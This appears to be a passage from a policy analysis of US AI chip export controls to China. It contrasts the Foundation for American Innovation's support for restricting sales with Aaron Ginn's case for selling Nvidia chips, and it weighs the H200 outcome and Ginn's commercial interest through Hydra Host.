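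The administration already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the bill's larger effects would be to make the ban hard for a future president to reverse and to give Congress a say on the H200. The bill is still milder than Hammond's position in April 2025. He wanted to keep even the H20 out of China, while the bill would leave the more powerful H200 open to case-by-case approval.

The House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 to 212 on 22 July, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. Both fights were mainly about the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The chip measures had much broader support. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding them to the bill. Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators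 needed. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had passed it.

FAI probably deserves only a little of the credit. The bills had cleared committee by April, and in July, six weeks before Hammond's letter, Chow (2026) reported the move to put them in the defence bill in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The Nvidia scandal then made opposition much harder. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully, with White House support, to have a similar measure removed from the defence bill. The letter probably mattered mainly because it showed Republican leaders that conservative groups outside Congress were on the same side.

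### Selling to everyone else

FAI does not oppose chip exports in general. In early 2026 it published *An Allied World on the American AI Stack*, a plan for getting other countries to build on American chips, data-centre systems and models before credible alternatives appear. Its authors work outside FAI: Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sarosh Nagar at University College London and Liam Patell at the research group GovAI. They wanted an export programme focused on treaty allies and important "swing states" in the Global South, which might otherwise turn to China.

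Leicht and Ball made a related argument in *The Race Worth Winning*, which FAI released for an AI summit in India. They warned "middle powers", countries with strong industry and institutions but no frontier AI developers, against waiting for a home-grown system that never arrives. These countries are the natural customers for an American AI stack.

The export plan and the China controls depend on each other. A Chinese company might rent American chips in any swing-state data centre that runs them, as the suspicions about Megaspeed showed. The more the export plan succeeds, the more Washington will need location checks and rules on remote access. But those checks make American chips less attractive to governments that do not want Washington auditing their data centres.

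### Risk, regulation and the Anthropic case

FAI's staff differ in how much change they expect from AI. According to the TBPN summary, Hammond expected that within four years AI would be powerful enough to make the trade mistakes of 2025 look trivial. Michael Lachanski, an FAI research fellow, argued in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* that the median American's living standards, measured by economic output per person, would improve only modestly over the next decade. Both forecasts could be right, since AI could transform warfare and espionage well before it raises average incomes much, but they give a government quite different reasons for urgency.

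Several of the staff's proposals deal with dangerous AI capabilities. In a response to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Blaine Dillingham, Daniel King and Soham Mehta proposed a standard way to give some users more access than others to advanced AI hacking abilities. They also outlined a system for monitoring AI agents, stepping in when necessary and reporting incidents. Ball criticised a safeguards clause that the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, had proposed for AI contracts. He thought the clause's defects would defeat both its own aims and the administration's wider AI goals.

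Hammond welcomed the White House's AI framework in an article titled *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress*. FAI's newsletter lists the article but doesn't give FAI's position on whether federal law should override state AI laws.

FAI opposed the administration most strongly over Anthropic, the AI developer that the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk. Tim Hwang, FAI's general counsel, and Sam Roland, a research fellow, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for an emergency stay. They argued that any American company is entitled to the process Congress has set before the government excludes it from contracts on security grounds. FAI's president, Zach Graves, and its executive vice president, Max Bodach, published *Blacklisting Anthropic Weakens U.S. AI Leadership*. Because they run the organisation, the piece is about as close to an official FAI view as its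 AI work gets. Anthropic is one of the companies that have supported FAI or sponsored its events. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026.

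## Ginn's case for selling American AI chips abroad

Aaron Ginn argues that the United States will keep its lead by getting as many people as possible to build on American chips, including Chinese developers. Samuel Hammond and his colleagues at FAI, by contrast, want advanced chips to stay scarce in China. Ginn made his case in opinion pieces between May and August 2025, mostly in the *Wall Street Journal*, while Washington was blocking Nvidia's H20 sales to China and then allowing them again.

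### From market share to dependence

Ginn (2025) wrote in *US needs a new Monroe Doctrine*, a Fox News article, that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He blamed American policy, which had made the sales illegal, rather than better Chinese chips. He gave no source for the figures. They are also a poor measure of harm, since a company can lose share in a fast-growing market and still sell more than before. The export controls were also meant to cut Nvidia's sales in China.

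Ginn cared more about who took the other half, which he thought was Huawei. The company was building its own chips, software and data-centre systems. He gave the most detail in *The Compute Cold War* (2025), an article that RealClearDefense published before RealClearWire did. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip, he wrote, had about 60 percent of the inference capacity of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's platform had grown from 400,000 developers in 2021 to 1.5 million by 2023 and 3.3 million by March 2025, while more than five million developers wrote code for American chips.

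Ginn thought export controls were speeding up Huawei's growth, but his figures don't clearly show that. The platform nearly quadrupled between 2021 and 2023, and the controls began only partway through that period. It then roughly doubled by March 2025, under tighter controls.

Developers matter to Ginn because of CUDA, the software platform they use to run calculations on Nvidia chips. To move CUDA code to Huawei chips, a company has to rewrite it, test it and make it fast again, which costs more the more code the company has. Each new user also makes CUDA a little more attractive to others, because more people know it and write tools for it.

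In *Don't Surrender China's AI Market*, published in the *Journal* that July, Ginn (2025) compared buying Nvidia hardware to buying a PlayStation, which doesn't turn the buyer into Sony. China could likewise have the hardware while the United States kept the platform. In the Fox article, he wrote, "Power comes from ubiquity, not scarcity." On this view, each sale ties a Chinese company to American technology and takes a customer from Huawei, while a ban gives Huawei that customer and a reason to improve.

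### A Monroe Doctrine for AI

In 1823 President James Monroe told the European powers to stay out of the Western Hemisphere. Ginn pointed out that the United States was too weak to enforce this alone and relied on British naval power. He wanted a similar policy for computing, with a firm American claim and partners who had their own reasons to support it.

Ginn's plan has three parts. The United States would export so much American AI hardware that other countries would come to depend on it as much as they do on the dollar. It would also bring Latin America into its supply chain, making semiconductors and power systems at home while its neighbours made cheaper components. He named Nayib Bukele of El Salvador and Javier Milei of Argentina as willing partners. In Asia, the United States would give Japan, South Korea and Taiwan open access to American technology and customers, and court Singapore,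 Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam before China did.

Apart from the complaint about Nvidia's lost share, this plan is compatible with a ban on sales to China. Ginn wrote of saturating "the free world" and said export controls should hamper America's adversaries. He described American chips as already "hardened at the hardware level for security and compliance", but did not explain how. A month later he also argued for sales to China. Selling there needs a stronger argument, because an ally may be content to keep buying from a supplier it knows, while China's government wants its own suppliers.

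Ginn objected to how the Biden administration's diffusion rule treated friendlier countries. The rule gave a small group of close allies nearly free access to AI chips, capped sales to most other countries and shut out adversaries. Ginn later complained that it grouped Portugal and Switzerland with Yemen and Ukraine. In *The Case for Exporting American AI*, his *Journal* article of 28 May 2025, he argued that the rule had given China an opening to dominate the market. He praised President Trump for rescinding the rule two days before companies had to comply, and for agreeing to sell chips to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

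Critics of the Gulf deals worried that China would get access to the chips indirectly. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said the data centres should create jobs in Pennsylvania or Ohio instead. Ginn replied that the deals would extend American infrastructure and leverage. He later added that the Saudi and Emirati deals would use only about 3.4 percent of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's expected 2027 output. That figure helps ease fears of a shortage, but it doesn't show who would end up using the chips.

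He also wanted penalties for choosing Huawei: tariffs on Chinese AI chips, a global registry of companies that used Huawei's AI systems, and possible blacklisting. These measures are much more coercive than the "open markets" he praised in July, and they could put off the undecided countries he hoped to attract.

### Would Beijing accept dependence?

Ginn's *Journal* article of 6 August, *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, drew a reply from Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, and Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council. In The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), they called the controls a speed bump that was never supposed to stop China completely. Like Hammond, they cited DeepSeek's founder, who named chip controls as his company's biggest constraint.

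Their main objection was that Ginn treated China as an ordinary customer. A company in a market economy may stay with a supplier because leaving is expensive. But they wrote that China's government had spent decades replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that President Xi Jinping was backing efforts to replace Nvidia long before Washington restricted the company's exports. If so, selling China more chips would help it while it built the replacement.

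Ginn's own research supports them on this. In *The Compute Cold War* he described an April 2025 Politburo study session at which Xi singled out Nvidia's combination of hardware and software and called for a complete Chinese AI ecosystem. Since Xi already regards China's reliance on CUDA as a weakness, he is unlikely to want more of it.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* (2025) summarised Ginn's answer, and a reader posted what appears to be his full letter below the article. He wrote that China's AI companies had kept advancing during the April-to-July ban on H20 sales, and that Z.ai relied on chips more advanced than the H20. He added that smugglers had moved a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months.

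A three-month ban is far too short to test this. Developers almost certainly trained that summer's models on chips they already had. The smuggling and Z.ai's better chips are evidence that hardware got past the controls, but also that Chinese companies badly wanted it. In May, Ginn himself wrote that China had used loopholes to get billions of dollars' worth of American chips, "turbocharging" its AI work. If the chips helped that much, having fewer of them should have slowed China down. Ginn's stronger argument is that Washington cannot keep the chips out of China. He compared trying to do so to swimming up a waterfall.

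Ginn was more convincing about the risk of China copying Nvidia's chips. Pottinger and Tobin had suggested that Beijing would manipulate Nvidia into revealing how it designs them. Ginn answered that they were confusing buying a semiconductor with making one, and that an Nvidia chip without CUDA is an expensive paperweight.

The posted letter doesn't answer the argument about Beijing's replacement policy. Ginn came closer in a TBPN interview that month. According to TBPN Digest's *Nvidia H20 export debate* (2025), he noted that Chinese companies were under pressure to justify their orders for American chips. He thought more sales would widen this split between Beijing and private business. This is his best reply because it only requires Chinese companies to resist giving up American chips, even if Beijing wants to end the dependence.

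Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to Ginn's July article on other grounds. In *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling*, he wrote that American companies had accused Chinese firms of stealing technology in telecommunications, self-driving cars, cranes and semiconductors. Those firms then sold the results abroad below the market price, and the United States came to depend on them. The Trump administration was trying to undo this dependence, for example by investing in an American rare-earth mine, and Sobolik thought chip sales would work against that effort.

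Ginn could accept much of that history. He said the United States should do to China with semiconductors what China had done to it with cheap manufacturing. A country can reduce its own dependence while increasing its rival's. But large sales would leave Nvidia dependent on Chinese orders, which Beijing could withhold. In a later letter, Sobolik disputed the claim that controls were hurting Nvidia, quoting Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, as saying that demand for computing was growing "exponentially".

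Ginn often compares chips to 5G, where Huawei built much of the world's equipment. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) criticised the White House for using the same model, and Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* doubted that sales would create lasting dependence. One important weakness in the comparison is that a phone company can't cheaply take down thousands of antennas, while an AI developer buys new chips every few years anyway and can move its models to a different make if it pays to rewrite the code.

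### What happened when China could buy

Trump's decision to allow sales of the more powerful H200 gave Ginn's theory a better test. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing held most of the chips back. The first ones reached China only in August 2026, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

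By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly offered limited numbers for training AI models and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips where possible.

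Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said the company was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why.

Ginn was right about the companies, though Pottinger and Tobin were right about the Chinese government. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. 정 (2026) reported in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*, for the South Korean news site iNews24, that companies had also ordered more than 10 million units of the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. Nvidia planned to make only 6 million over the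 next year or two.

The split Ginn described does exist, but Beijing overruled the companies on the H200. That greatly weakens his case, since Washington gains little leverage from customers whose own government can stop them from buying. The RTX orders could strengthen it again, because many Chinese developers will keep working with Nvidia's software if the cards arrive in the numbers ordered.

Ginn's claim that every American chip in a Chinese researcher's hands takes a customer from a Chinese chipmaker assumes that the chipmaker has chips to spare. Ginn wrote in July 2025 that Huawei would probably ship millions of AI chips within a year. But in September 2026 Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company was limiting sales abroad because it could not meet demand at home. During such a shortage, an Nvidia chip sold to China mostly adds to China's computing power, and might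 free a Huawei chip for export to one of the countries Ginn wants to win over.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official, similarly argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei could not catch Nvidia. He also argued that the controls showed signs of working.

Ginn may still prove right over a longer period. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025), Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, agreed with him that controls had pushed China to build its own chips. In early December 2026, about two weeks after Washington extended its rules to rented computing abroad, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance would move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. Ginn's theory predicts this response, though the companies still need Chinese manufacturers to make enough chips.

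The performance of Chinese models also gives him some support. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated on 3 December 2026 that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That is a small gap after four years of controls. But reports that a Chinese company trained the earlier Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips make it hard to know how far behind China would be if the controls had worked. The economics blog Noahpinion still judged that the United States was ahead in models, computing power and revenue.

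### Hydra Host

Ginn runs Hydra Host, a company that depends on Nvidia chips. It began in 2021 by serving cryptocurrency miners and later moved to AI, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is backing a startup*. It gives data-centre owners software, called Brokkr, for setting up and renting out AI chips, then finds them customers and takes a cut. The customers, who rent whole machines rather than sharing them, include companies that train models and companies that run them for others.

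In June 2026 Hydra Host (2026) announced that it had raised $100 million. Kindred Ventures led the round, and Nvidia, ARK Invest and Founders Fund took part. The Next Web repeated a report that valued the company at close to $800 million. Hydra Host said in *Tokens Are the New Oil. We're Building the Refinery* (2026) that it owned no chips, worked with more than 60 data centres in 18 countries and had $2.8 billion in booked contracts. In its press release of the same day, it put the number of data centres at more than 50.

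Ginn therefore has a clear commercial interest in wide sales of Nvidia chips. His *Journal* articles disclosed part of this interest by naming his company. Nvidia used X to promote his August 2025 letter and invested in Hydra Host the following year, when Ginn called the chipmaker "our strategic partner". Hydra Host did not list Nvidia among its existing investors, so the investment probably came after the articles. His argument also closely follows that of Huang, who was still saying in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

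Hydra Host's interest in chip exports is most direct outside China. The company says governments across the Western Hemisphere are building AI capacity on its platform, and its *Hydra Blog* lists its support for a deployment of Nvidia chips in El Salvador, whose president Ginn had praised on Fox. The company would lose business if rules made it harder for such countries to buy chips. Apart from now having Nvidia as a shareholder, it has less obvious reason to want chips sold to China, since those sales could leave fewer for its partners.

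Ginn's financial interest is a good reason to check his numbers, particularly those on Nvidia's losses, but it doesn't settle whether he is right. Beijing's treatment of the H200 is much better evidence against his position than his investor list is.

### Where Ginn and FAI's staff disagree

Ginn and FAI's AI staff agree on much. FAI's plan for exporting the American AI stack is close to the first part of Ginn's Monroe Doctrine. They may also agree on chipmaking equipment. In May 2025 Ginn wrote that regulating foreign access to this equipment would not work, but according to TBPN Digest he said in August that it and chip-design software were the real weak point. If that summary is accurate, he had moved close to Dean Ball's view.

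Ginn and FAI disagree about selling chips to China. In September 2025, when Ginn may still have been on FAI's board, its paper *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* argued that hardware was America's one undeniable advantage. The United States had nearly 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing resources, but most of the computing capacity for the 2030s had yet to be built, and China might build it faster. In a TBPN interview that December, as summarised by TBPN Digest, Ginn still called for sales to China and compared export controls to the failed effort to contain Huawei in 5G.

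Ginn and Hammond both start from China's advantage in electricity. Ginn wrote that China could generate 2.5 times as much as the United States, and concluded that Washington should worry less about chips and build more power plants. Hammond concluded that chips were the only thing holding China back. Hammond's reasoning is better for the next few years, because the United States can withhold chips much faster than it can expand its grid.

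Much of the dispute is about timing. Ginn wants to lock in an American lead "for a generation", and the benefits of a software platform take years to arrive. He expected a long struggle over hardware and developers, and dismissed the idea that the contest would end once someone built a model like "the bomb". Hammond expects AI to become enormously powerful within about four years. If he is right, the computing power China has in those years matters more than which software its programmers prefer in 2040.

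Ginn has written little about AI safety in his articles on chips. In pieces from May to July 2025, he warns of surveillance and sabotage through Chinese hardware but does not discuss whether developers can control very capable systems. In the Fox article, he mentions artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, as something China might reach independently. His quoted remarks in the June 2026 funding announcement were about data centres and customers.
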